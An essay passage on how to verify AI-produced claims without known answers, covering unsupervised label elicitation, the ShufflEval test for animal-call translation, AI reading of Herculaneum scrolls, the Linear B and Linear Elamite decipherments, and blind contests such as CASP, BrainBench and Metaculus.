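**score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)**

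The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, chooses the most likely label according to the model, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues explain the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. The rule that a statement and its reverse cannot have the same label leaves four. Two of those favor honest behavior in one comparison and dishonest behavior in the other, so the label for one comparison doesn't help predict the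 label for the other. The remaining two are the fully correct set and the fully reversed one. The correct set scores higher because the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" means.

The results were impressive. The table shows accuracy after Llama models learned from different labels, with the best contrast-consistent probe for comparison.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Contrast-consistent search |
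|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except in the third row, where each came from a single human annotator. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Overall, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, although another AI model did the scoring. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

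The blog posts come closest to a superhuman claim, because people were right only 60% of the time. The human labels were also perfectly consistent, so the consistency rule passed every wrong answer the annotators gave.

ICM does not find concepts that the model lacks. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically, proving that methods of this family succeed when the expectations a model acquired in training already closely approximate the process that produced the data. This is plausible for school maths, which appears on a great many web pages, but there is no reason to expect it for sperm whale codas.

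Other researchers had trouble repeating the results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had finished labelling 256 examples. They could see the drop because they had the correct labels, but someone using ICM on a question with no known answers would not know when to stop.

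Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the misconceptions task. The consistency rule grouped answers that were all true or all false, so spotting one obvious falsehood revealed that the rest of its group was false too. This leak may account for some of the 90.9%.

Simpler methods also did surprisingly well. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from correct labels. Much of the benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

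Coherence also seems to matter. In the original experiments, a model learned better from ICM's labels than from randomly altered labels of the same accuracy. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same with opinion surveys, although ICM gave no significant gain for some countries, including Nigeria and Russia. This is encouraging if the coherent labels are mostly right, but a model would presumably learn coherent mistakes just as readily.

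Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests to find out when such methods fail. They tested contrast-consistent search and a method related to ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Accuracy on maths problems mostly fell by more than ten percentage points when the text said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

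In another test, at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the rest, if any, were malicious. None of the methods that worked without labels could rank a harmless command above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. Proposed decipherments and disease mechanisms are likely to be lopsided in the other direction, since nearly all of them are wrong. Lopsided data doesn't always do serious damage, since Canavan and colleagues found that training probes only on wrong solutions to maths problems did them little harm.

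Their last test bears most directly on the Indus seals. They mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct label, and found that the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. A method with this fault could return a confident and consistent set of Tamil readings for the seals even if the signs are emblems.

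## Checking whether a translation makes sense in order

A program that gave each whale coda a fixed, random English sentence would translate a repeated recording the same way every time, so repetition would not expose it. Its translation of a whole conversation, though, would probably be nonsense, with answers before questions and greetings after farewells. Paradise and colleagues built a test called ShufflEval on this idea. It doesn't require a correct translation to compare against, knowledge of what the animals were doing, or contact with them.

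### How ShufflEval works

The test has four steps:

1. Split the recording into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Rearrange the translated turns.
4. Ask a language model which order reads more naturally, without revealing which is the original.

A conversation with k turns has k! possible orders, so there are k! − 1 ways to rearrange it. The loss is the share of these that the judge prefers to the original:

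**ℓ(T) = (1 / (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(T, T′)**

T is the translation in its original order and T′ is a rearranged copy. The term ρ(T, T′) is 1 if the judge rates the rearranged copy as more plausible and 0 if it rates the original as more plausible. The sum covers every rearrangement. The score is one minus the loss, so a perfect result is 1 and guessing gives about 0.5.

Take three turns, shortened from a conversation that Paradise and colleagues made up. A young whale says "Mother, let's go for a dive soon" (1). Its mother replies "We only surfaced ten breaths ago" (2), and the young whale answers "It was fifty breaths" (3). A judge might compare the five rearrangements with the original like this:

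| Order | How it reads | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | The young whale corrects a number before anyone has mentioned one | Original |
| 2, 1, 3 | The correction no longer follows the claim | Original |
| 2, 3, 1 | They argue about the time, then the young whale asks to dive | Rearranged |
| 3, 1, 2 | The conversation opens with a correction | Original |
| 3, 2, 1 | The correction comes before the claim | Original |

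The loss is 1/5, so the score is 0.8, even though the translation is perfect by assumption. Six turns can be rearranged in 719 ways, which is too many to test, so Paradise and colleagues sampled ten rearrangements for each text. They asked about each one twice, swapping which version came first, because some models favour the option shown first.

### Why the translator must not see the other turns

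Suppose a program ignores the whales and makes up each turn separately. One order of its three sentences will read best, but the true order is equally likely to rank anywhere from best to worst of the six. The program's average score is therefore 0.5, but it will get a perfect score on one conversation in six, so a single short conversation proves very little. Over 100 such conversations, its average would exceed 0.6 only about 0.2% of the time.

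If the same program could see the whole conversation, it could invent a coherent dialogue and score close to 1. Of the three English versions of the Santali passage, only GPT-5's, about the Patna railway line, is faithful. GPT-4 invented the rosary, and GPT-3.5 invented the wild animals. Both mostly kept to one topic when they saw the article's first six paragraphs together. When they translated the paragraphs separately, GPT-4 wrote about a famine in Lanka, a day for missing people and the history of dreams, and GPT-3.5 moved from forest fires to a thirsty crow and then a hungry tiger. GPT-5 wrote about the railway in all six paragraphs.

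Asking a model to grade the English of a whole translation does not catch such inventions. On whole articles, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5 by this method, and more than 94% of both models' translations got at least 90 out of 100. But many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations got 0 when GPT-4 compared them with the English Wikipedia article.

Paragraphs are also harder to translate in isolation. In GPT-5's separate translation of the fourth paragraph, a railway minister lays two new roads because of the "Naga movement". In its translation of the whole article, the minister renews the railway line, which agrees with English Wikipedia. ShufflEval would probably miss this mistake, since the paragraph is still about the railway and still fits between its neighbours. Researchers also could not test the separate translations and then publish a smoother translation of the whole conversation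 as if it had passed, because the smoother version could contain inventions that were not in the translations they tested.

### Results on human and invented languages

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on 100 Wikipedia articles, ten in each of ten languages with little training data. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of each. To choose a judge, the researchers asked the models to tell the real paragraph order of the English versions from a shuffled one. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%, so they chose GPT-5. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English article.

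They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, to imitate the gap between animal and human communication. One species converses through tremors in rock, and its sentences are supposed to be chords spread out in space. For each language, the translators received a description of at least 67,000 characters covering the language and its speakers' culture, then translated short texts one sentence at a time.

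The table shows how closely ShufflEval agreed with the scores based on reference translations.

| Material | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,500 translations of single articles | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia | 15 translators, averaged over articles | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia | 10 languages, averaged over translators | 0.86 |
| Invented languages | 13 translators | 0.78 |
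| Invented languages | 10 languages | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.54 means ShufflEval accounts for only about 29% of the variation in quality between single translations. Some of the disagreement arises because Wikipedia articles in different languages are often not translations of each other. Averaging removes much of this noise. But the 0.96 is also partly due to comparing models as far apart as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5, and the test might rank translators of similar quality much less reliably. It looks useful for choosing between translators, but much less useful for deciding whether to believe one translated conversation.

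Some models may also have recognised the Patna railway and filled in details from memory, which would raise both scores and make them agree more closely. Paradise and colleagues used only articles created after 1 June 2024, but the English article on the railway still describes a 2021 deadline as in the future, so its text is probably older than most of the models.

The invented languages avoid this problem but are a poor substitute for whale communication. GPT-5 invented them, was one of the translators tested, and judged the results. Even for the species that speaks in chords, the texts were ordinary lists of sentences, each with an English equivalent. Nobody has a grammar of sperm whale codas to give a translator, and codas may have no English equivalents.

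### What a score above 0.5 establishes

An average reliably above 0.5 shows that the translations contain some information about the order of the calls. A program that makes up every turn afresh cannot achieve that. But a translator can pick up the order without understanding much else. Paradise and colleagues give the example of turns that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. They add that anyone who read the translations would probably notice the problem.

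Other clues to the order would be harder to notice. Suppose a boat gets closer during most recordings. A translator that works from raw audio could learn to produce greetings when the background is quiet and farewells when it is loud. As a negative control, researchers could give the translator stretches of the same recordings without animal calls. If those "translations" also scored above 0.5, the translator would be getting the order from the background.

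A fixed table of random sentences can also pass by luck. If whales usually open an exchange with the same coda, and the table happens to translate it as "hello", the table may beat 0.5 in many conversations. The calculation for 100 conversations doesn't apply, because the table makes the same lucky guess in all of them. Someone who tried thousands of tables and kept the one with the highest score would very likely find one like this.

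Consistent substitutions, like swapping "left" and "right" throughout, are still the hardest errors to catch. If a translator turned every mention of diving into singing, the whales' argument would make just as much sense. The pass rate could be close to 100% for a consistent substitution, but it is very low over many conversations for translations made up afresh each time. Nobody knows which kind of mistake an AI translator of whale codas would be more likely to make.

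A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a translator has failed, either. In another example from Paradise and colleagues, cows repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" four times, and one says "I'm hungry" in the middle. Of the 119 ways to rearrange these five turns, 23 leave the text unchanged and the others only move "I'm hungry", so a perfect translation would score about 0.5. A correct translation could also look disordered to a judge trained on human writing if whales organise their exchanges differently.

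The test needs long sequences whose parts depend on one another, so it helps little with short Indus seal inscriptions or with Linear A accounts, where a list could name sheep and wine in either order and make just as much sense.

### Whether recordings can replace experiments

Paradise and colleagues also ask how far researchers could get by recording animals instead of playing sounds to them. They consider a researcher who has a finite set of candidate translators, |F| in number, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on m independent recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ,

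**loss of the chosen translator ≤ lowest loss in the set + √(2 ln(|F|/δ) / m)**

With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, for example, the chosen translator's loss has a 99% chance of being within about 0.06 of the best. The loss could be ShufflEval's or any other measure between 0 and 1, including one that checks translations against the animals' location or feeding.

The comparison with experiments is deliberately generous to the experimenter. It assumes that n experiments always find the translator with the lowest loss, with each experiment supplying b bits of information about which one it is. If b is 1, every experiment halves the number of candidates. Suppose a recording costs at most a fraction ε of what an experiment costs, and the observer's budget is 1/c of the experimenter's. With 99% probability, the observer's translator is worse by at most

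**√(εc × (3b/2 + 10/n))**

If b is 1, a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, and the observer has a quarter of the budget, the gap is about 0.05. Paradise and colleagues argue that such a gap hardly matters while even rough translation is out of reach, though it could matter once translators become accurate. Under these assumptions, matching 1,000 experiments takes 600,000 independent recordings. If a recording costs a tenth as much as an experiment, the guaranteed gap grows to 0.78 out of a maximum of 1, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

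The theorem also does not account for the computing time needed to search through the candidates. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that experiments may be especially valuable for making fine distinctions, studying situations missing from the recordings, and finding out what would have happened if an animal had heard something else.

Those exceptions matter a lot because the theorem is about loss, and a translator can have a low loss and still be wrong. The translator that confuses diving with singing has the same ShufflEval loss as the correct one. More recordings would not distinguish the two, but playing the call and seeing whether the whales dive might. The comparison leaves out this benefit of experiments because it assumes that experimenters are also only looking for the translator with the lowest loss.

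### Reading sealed scrolls through a small window

The Vesuvius Challenge, an open contest launched in 2023, also withholds context to guard against invented text. Participants try to read papyrus scrolls from Herculaneum that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79. Unrolling the scrolls can destroy them, so researchers scan them with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flatten it by computer. The ink is mostly carbon, like the charred papyrus, so its traces in the scan are faint and a neural network has to pick them out. Context is withheld because a network that had learned Greek might fill in plausible letters that aren't on the papyrus.

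Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*. Their network processes a square of papyrus only about 0.6 mm wide, smaller than any letter it detected. They trained it to recognise ink, not letters or words, using opened fragments whose writing shows clearly in infrared photographs. It therefore cannot fit a stroke to the surrounding word, just as an isolated translator cannot fit a turn to the rest of the conversation.

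In the first version of their preprint, from June 2026, Angelotti and colleagues wrote that this made it "practically impossible" for the network to invent whole letters from a knowledge of language. A later version describes the small window and the training on fragments only as safeguards, which is easier to defend. After learning from the fragments, the network trained for five rounds on its own predictions from the scroll, after an expert had refined them. An expert who reads Greek could pass on to the network expectations about where the strokes should go. Even within a 0.6 mm window, a network could extend a faint stroke, and one extra stroke can turn a lambda (Λ) into an alpha (Α).

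The researchers also trained a series of networks on successive sets of these labels and tested them on a column that had supplied no labels. More of the column's text became visible with the networks trained on later sets. This suggests that the networks had learned something that applies to new papyrus, although nobody had a correct reading of that column to score them against.

Nine papyrologists then transcribed the scroll, PHerc. 1667. They accepted a reading if the flattened surface closely followed the papyrus in the scan, the letters looked the same in repeated runs, and reviewers either endorsed it independently or reached a consensus. They marked uncertain letters, bracketed letters they restored where the papyrus was lost, and left about 33 of the 860 square centimetres of writing surface undeciphered. The surviving text, the lower parts of 22 columns, seems to come from a Stoic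 treatise on ethics. Where the text continues for several lines, its grammar is good evidence that the letters are real, since a network that was never given a whole word would be very unlikely to produce continuous Greek by chance.

The strongest check comes from a different scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, which contestants first read at length in 2023. A new scan with pixels less than a third as wide shows the ink directly, so people can compare it with the earlier reading. Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) reports that the two match "one-to-one". This is about as close to ground truth as anyone can get without opening the scroll. But the match doesn't guarantee that the reading of PHerc. 1667 is correct, because ink recipes and preservation vary from scroll to scroll, and the ink in PHerc. 1667 is harder to see.

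Readers' expectations matter more when the image is poor. In a third scroll, PHerc. 139, the network produced broad, broken strokes. Papyrologists read the title as Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8, restoring three letters of the author's name. The restoration is sensible because Philodemus is by far the best-attested Epicurean in the library, but they would have expected to find his name for the same reason.

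Work continues on other scrolls. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) announced a $50,000 prize in November 2026 for readable text from that scroll, after a review of 25 submissions. Several submissions had identified exactly the same area, which is encouraging, but the contestants probably all used the same scan, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a new scan would be.

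Even a perfect image of the ink would only show which letters were written, not what they mean. In June, Angelotti and colleagues translated a phrase in column 21 of PHerc. 1667 as "being greatly wise and celebrated". The later version has "being arrogant and feeling haughty", although the Greek words are the same. Both translations are fluent, and scholars could correct the first because they know Greek from thousands of other texts. If a translator of whale codas turned an insult into a compliment, nobody would know enough to correct it.

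## Predicting evidence that was not used

The sharper scan of PHerc. Paris. 4 was a good test of the earlier reading because scholars had settled on the letters before anyone saw it. Philosophers call this kind of success *prediction*. They call building a claim to fit evidence already in hand *accommodation*, and many of them think accommodation gives a claim weaker support.

Sukumar Rajagopal, a software engineer in Chennai, interpreted one Indus seal by accommodation. The seal shows five swastikas in a row, followed by two vertical lines. *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* (Hammer, 2025) describes how Rajagopal came across a NASA page tracing the path of Venus across the sky, thought the path looked like the swastika, and concluded that the seal marked the end of the planet's eight-year cycle. Another amateur in Chennai reads most of the seals as shipping instructions. Rajagopal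 may be right, but he kept looking until he found something that fitted, and people who do that usually find something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both make the same claim, and it fits the same 99 flips, but we should trust the second person far more about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some way of predicting them.

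How well evidence tests a claim depends on how easily a false claim could have fitted the same evidence. Whether the claim came before the evidence doesn't matter in itself. Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students, and claims that the result is the class average. The claim comes straight from the data, yet the data prove it, because a false average would not have fitted them. Some philosophers have denied that prediction has any special value. John Stuart Mill thought it impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes argued that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its merits. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, finds considerable disagreement about why prediction matters.

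Old evidence can therefore work as well as new evidence if nobody used it to form the claim. The drift in Mercury's orbit was already known by 1915, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that it still counted as a novel success for general relativity because Einstein had not built the theory around it. That argument is hard to make for a language model, whose training data may have described the evidence. Evidence that nobody had collected when the model made its claim avoids the problem. Unpublished results can sometimes work too, as when a hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist matched a laboratory's unpublished finding.

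A prediction is a good test only if a false claim would probably fail it. "The next seal will name an official" is too vague, because a determined reader can find an official in almost any row of signs. "The next seal will have about five signs" is specific, but it can't favor one reading over another because every rival reading predicts it too. The claimant also has to fix the prediction before seeing the evidence, and report the misses along with the hits. If researchers test 200 possible links between infant experiences and later habits, such as early weaning and nail-biting, about ten will look real at the usual 5% threshold even if none are.

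### The tripod tablet

The decipherment of Linear B passed a test that met all these conditions. Ventris had arranged the signs in a grid according to which ones seemed to share a consonant or a vowel. He then used Cretan place names such as Amnisos to propose sounds for a few signs, and used the grid to extend those sounds to others. The words began to look like Greek. In November 1952, Ventris and the Cambridge linguist John Chadwick finished an article that gave values for 65 signs, seven of them tentative.

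The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had found more tablets at Pylos, in southwestern Greece, that year. According to *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970), they were cleaned over the winter, and nobody examined them carefully until the following spring. In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the values on some of the tablets. One, now called Ta 641, lists pots, with a small drawing of each kind. The table gives the clearest entries.

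| Drawing | Number | Words beside it, in Ventris's values | Meaning as Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-legged cauldron | 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods |
| Vessel with four handles | 1 | *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | Larger vessel, four-handled |
| Vessel with three handles | 2 | *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | Two larger vessels, three-handled |
| Vessel with four handles | 1 | *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | Smaller vessel, four-handled |
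| Vessel with three handles | 1 | *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | Smaller vessel, three-handled |
| Vessel with no handles | 1 | *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | Smaller vessel, without handles |

The ending *-o-we* means "ear", the usual Greek word for the handle of a pot. The grammar also fits, because early Greek had a special form for two of a thing. The tablet has that form, *ti-ri-po-de*, beside the numeral 2, and *ti-ri-po* for single tripods. Blegen asked whether coincidence was excluded.

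Chadwick called the odds against coincidence astronomical. A rough estimate that favours the sceptic gives smaller but still convincing odds. Suppose the values were wrong, the spelling rules were so loose that any group of signs could pass for some Greek word, and one such word in fifty happened to suit the drawing beside it. The words for the tripod, the four-handled vessel and the handleless vessel would then all suit their drawings about once in 125,000 tablets. The three-handled vessels don't change this estimate because their name combines the start of "tripod" with the ending of "four-handled".

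Blegen wrote about the most striking tablet he had found. Even if he had tried a hundred, the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck would be only about 1 in 1,250. If correct values would almost certainly have produced such a fit, this result would raise the probability that a decipherment is correct from 1% to about 93%, before counting any other evidence.

Chadwick found more evidence in 1955, while sorting damaged fragments in the museum at Heraklion. One piece joined a well-known tablet with drawings of horses and foals. It supplied the missing first words of the tablet's two lines, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which are close to the Greek for "horses" and "asses". This match is a little weaker, because the scribe drew both animals in much the same way.

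Ta 641 also has entries that are still hard to interpret. No known Greek word clearly fits *qe-to*, the name beside three narrow-necked jars. Scholars cannot tell which of several proposed translations of the tripod descriptions is right, although one of the tripods seems to have had its legs burnt off. The tablet strongly confirmed the sound values, but it could not confirm every translation that Ventris and Chadwick made with them.

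### Beattie's objections

The tablet finally convinced Emmett Bennett, the American editor of the Pylos texts, who had disliked Ventris's freedom to supply missing consonants. But Arthur Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh and one of Chadwick's former teachers, never accepted the decipherment. Ventris died in a car crash as Beattie's attack was going to press, so Chadwick had to answer it alone, in *Minoan Linear B*.

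Beattie admitted that many words made good sense, but he suspected that the argument was circular, because Ventris might have used those same words to find the sound values. Chadwick replied with an example in English, a coded message with nouns XYZ and ZYX, verbs XY and ZY, and adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. Anyone who guesses that XYZ is GOD also gets DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, whereas a wrong guess produces nonsense in the other five. Linear B words overlap in the same way, so it doesn't matter which ones Ventris started from. This is a good reply, but the tripod tablet is better evidence, because Ventris had not seen its words when he found the sound values.

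Critics also objected that the spelling rules allowed too many readings. Linear B leaves out many consonants, so a single sign such as *ka* could, by their count, represent as many as seventy Greek syllables, and a word of three signs might have 343,000 readings. Chadwick answered that many of these choices exclude one another, and that the result also has to be a real word that suits its context. The objection has some force against a word on its own, as it does against the Semitic roots in Linear A, but much less when the word has to mean "four-handled" because it appears beside a picture of a four-handled pot.

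Ventris had argued that one eight-sign word, out of 200 billion possible sequences, exactly matched a Greek name. Beattie (1956) replied in a footnote to *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*, "But given 200 billion variations, anything may happen." That gets the probability backwards, since having more possible sequences makes any particular match less likely. Beattie would have had a point if he had asked how many of the 200 billion Ventris would have accepted as a Greek name, because without that number we can't tell how impressive the match was.

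Beattie also noted that three words in a list of spices, a third of the total, were misspelt by the standards of later Greek. Chadwick's general answer was that the tablets are about a thousand years older than classical Greek. That answer could be used to excuse almost any misfit, so it is most convincing where linguists had worked out the older form beforehand, as they had for *qe-to-ro*. The classical Greek for "four" begins with *t*, but linguists had inferred from related languages, such as Latin with its *quattuor*, that Greek must once have had a *kw* sound there. The spelling on the tablets was therefore another successful prediction.

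Critics emphasized an actual mistake on the tablet, where the entry for one large four-handled vessel uses the form for two. Chadwick blamed the scribe, who was about to write an entry for two vessels on the same line. Decipherers could abuse this kind of excuse as easily as free spelling, but here they need it only once, and the scribe gets the number right elsewhere on the tablet.

The bibliography of *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson, 2019) lists a 1959 newspaper article by Beattie subtitled "Comparison with the Piltdown hoax", a reference to the forged fossil skull. Fraud or a leak would make the tablet worthless as evidence, because Ventris could then have fitted his sign values to it. Either is hard to believe, since a journal already had the values in 1952 and Blegen, who had the tablets, did the reading himself. A new Linear A tablet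 with helpful drawings could test Di Mino's proposed values in the same way.

### Linear Elamite and the silver beakers

Nobody has yet found a text that confirms a decipherment of Linear Elamite the way the tripod tablet confirmed the decipherment of Linear B. People in southern Iran used Linear Elamite between about 2300 and 1880 BCE. Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues wrote in *Breaking the Code* (2022) that a successful decipherment is probably one of the few definitive results in the humanities. Their own decipherment of the script may be one, but the evidence so far is much less decisive than it was for Linear B.

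The decipherment of Linear Elamite rests mainly on proper names. Monuments excavated at Susa carry texts in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian, which scholars can read. The texts share some names and titles but are not translations of each other. These shared words helped earlier scholars identify a few signs. *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues, 2022) counts only 12 correct identifications before 2018.

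The French archaeologist François Desset made the breakthrough with a set of inscribed silver beakers. He noticed a recurring group of four signs that began with the known sign for *shi* and ended with the same sign twice, which fitted the name of Shilhaha, a king of about 1950 BCE. Another recurring group had the known sign for *r* in the right place for Eparti, who was probably Shilhaha's father. The new sound values then revealed further names. With 77 signs, a random group of four would begin with *shi* and end in a doubled sign only about once in 5,900 times. But Desset was searching through hundreds of signs for any royal name that fitted, which made a chance match more likely. The first match is therefore weaker evidence than the way each name helped him read the next.

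Desset and colleagues also compared the beakers with nine cuneiform inscriptions, some by the same rulers. Two texts of a later king were the most useful, since they share titles and whole phrases with the beakers. But scholars understand Elamite, which has no known relatives, far less well than Greek. Hammer reports that Desset can sound out 1,810 of the 1,863 known signs but understands only a few words. A wrong sound in an unknown word would be very hard to notice.

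The beakers' provenance is also a worry. Seven of the eight key inscriptions belong to the Mahboubian collection in London and the other to the Norwegian collector Martin Schøyen, according to ScienceAlert. The Mahboubian family says an ancestor dug up its vessels in southwestern Iran, but has no documents to prove it. Four of the nine cuneiform texts used for comparison also come from the family's published catalogue. Of the 40 Linear Elamite texts listed in 2022, 17 did not come from regular excavations, and those 17 contain about 70% of the signs.

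Tests on 13 metal samples from some of the beakers pointed to ancient silver and found none of the usual modern contaminants. That makes forgery less likely, although someone could have engraved an old vessel. A forger who copied signs at random is very unlikely to have written the names of related kings. But a forger who knew the few published sign values might have invented the rest, and Desset would then have recovered those invented values. Invented values would probably produce gibberish when applied to the stones from Susa. The excavated texts, which contain about 600 signs, are therefore the best check available now. Desset and colleagues find names in them, including a place they read as Huposhan.

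They dismissed another vessel, which came from the art market, as probably a fake because its text was meaningless when read with their values. They may be right, and the result shows that their values don't make every text meaningful. But a decipherer who sets aside the texts that don't make sense can't use them to discover that the values are wrong. Any future test should include every excavated text, whether or not it makes sense.

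Specialists are divided. Manfred Krebernik of the University of Jena finds the case "mostly convincing", according to The Jerusalem Post. Jacob Dahl of Oxford told Hammer that much of it is "complete rubbish". Dahl suspects that some signs stand for whole words, whereas Desset thinks they all represent sounds. Krebernik told Smithsonian Magazine (*Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?*) that a script made up only of sound signs would be innovative, if the decipherment is correct in every detail. *A researcher’s quest to decipher a 4,000-year-old script from Iran* (Arab News, April 2026) reported that Desset had worked on 45 inscriptions and wanted to move on to an even older script.

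Newly excavated texts could settle much of this if Desset and colleagues left their 77 values unchanged. They would also have to decide in advance which shapes count as the same sign, because their catalogue lists 348 shapes, at least five of which stand for *ha*. The ideal find would be a text with a full Akkadian translation beside it. An inscription from a building whose cuneiform bricks name the king would also be a good test of whether the values produce that king's name. If new texts kept containing unfamiliar signs where whole words belong, Dahl would probably be right.

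### Blind contests in science

Decipherers have to wait for a lucky find, but scientists can arrange a supply of unseen evidence. Protein researchers have done so since 1994 in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which a laboratory may need months or years to measure. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Entrants receive each protein's amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare each prediction with the measured shape, without knowing who submitted it.

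The main score for a single protein is

**GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4**

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, the score is 82.5. On the hardest proteins, the best entrant's typical score was about 40 in 2016 and nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on those proteins and 92.4 on all of them. Researchers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

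A wrong shape has almost no chance of scoring 90, because hundreds of amino acids have to be in the right place at once. Entrants also cannot publish only their successes. Biologists were therefore willing to trust AlphaFold on proteins that nobody had measured. Their trust should still depend on how closely a new problem resembles the ones in the contest. In the 2024 round, entrants predicted single proteins very well but did poorly on RNA molecules unlike any with a known structure.

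BrainBench applies a similar idea to the results of experiments. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues introduced it in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2024). They took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different, still plausible result. For example, activity in a brain region might fall instead of rising. Experts and language models then tried to pick the original.

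The researchers did not ask the models for an opinion. They measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called *perplexity*:

**perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word or word fragment)**

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Luo, Love and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests they used the background and methods, not just awkward edits.

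The test is easier than judging a new hypothesis, because one of the two results is always right. An accuracy of 81.4% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, which would raise the probability of a disease mechanism from a prior of 1% to only about 4%. The method may also work against real discoveries, because a model that picks whatever is least surprising will do well on ordinary papers but is likely to reject results that overturn a field's assumptions.

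### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests use future events as unseen evidence. The website Metaculus publishes questions, such as whether a law will pass by a certain date, along with the rules for settling them. Forecasters submit probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

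Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) separately compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The points are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the right answer 61% when the opponent gave it 50%, while a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

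These results are good evidence that the bots can forecast the kinds of events Metaculus asks about over a few months. They are weaker evidence about distant events, because an error too small to notice over a month can grow. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month and a bot thinks the chance is 1%. It would take several hundred one-month questions like this to expose the mistake. Over five years, however, the bot would give the government a 55% chance of surviving when the true chance is 30%. The world may also change in ways that a record of short-range questions does not cover.

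### Right predictions from wrong theories

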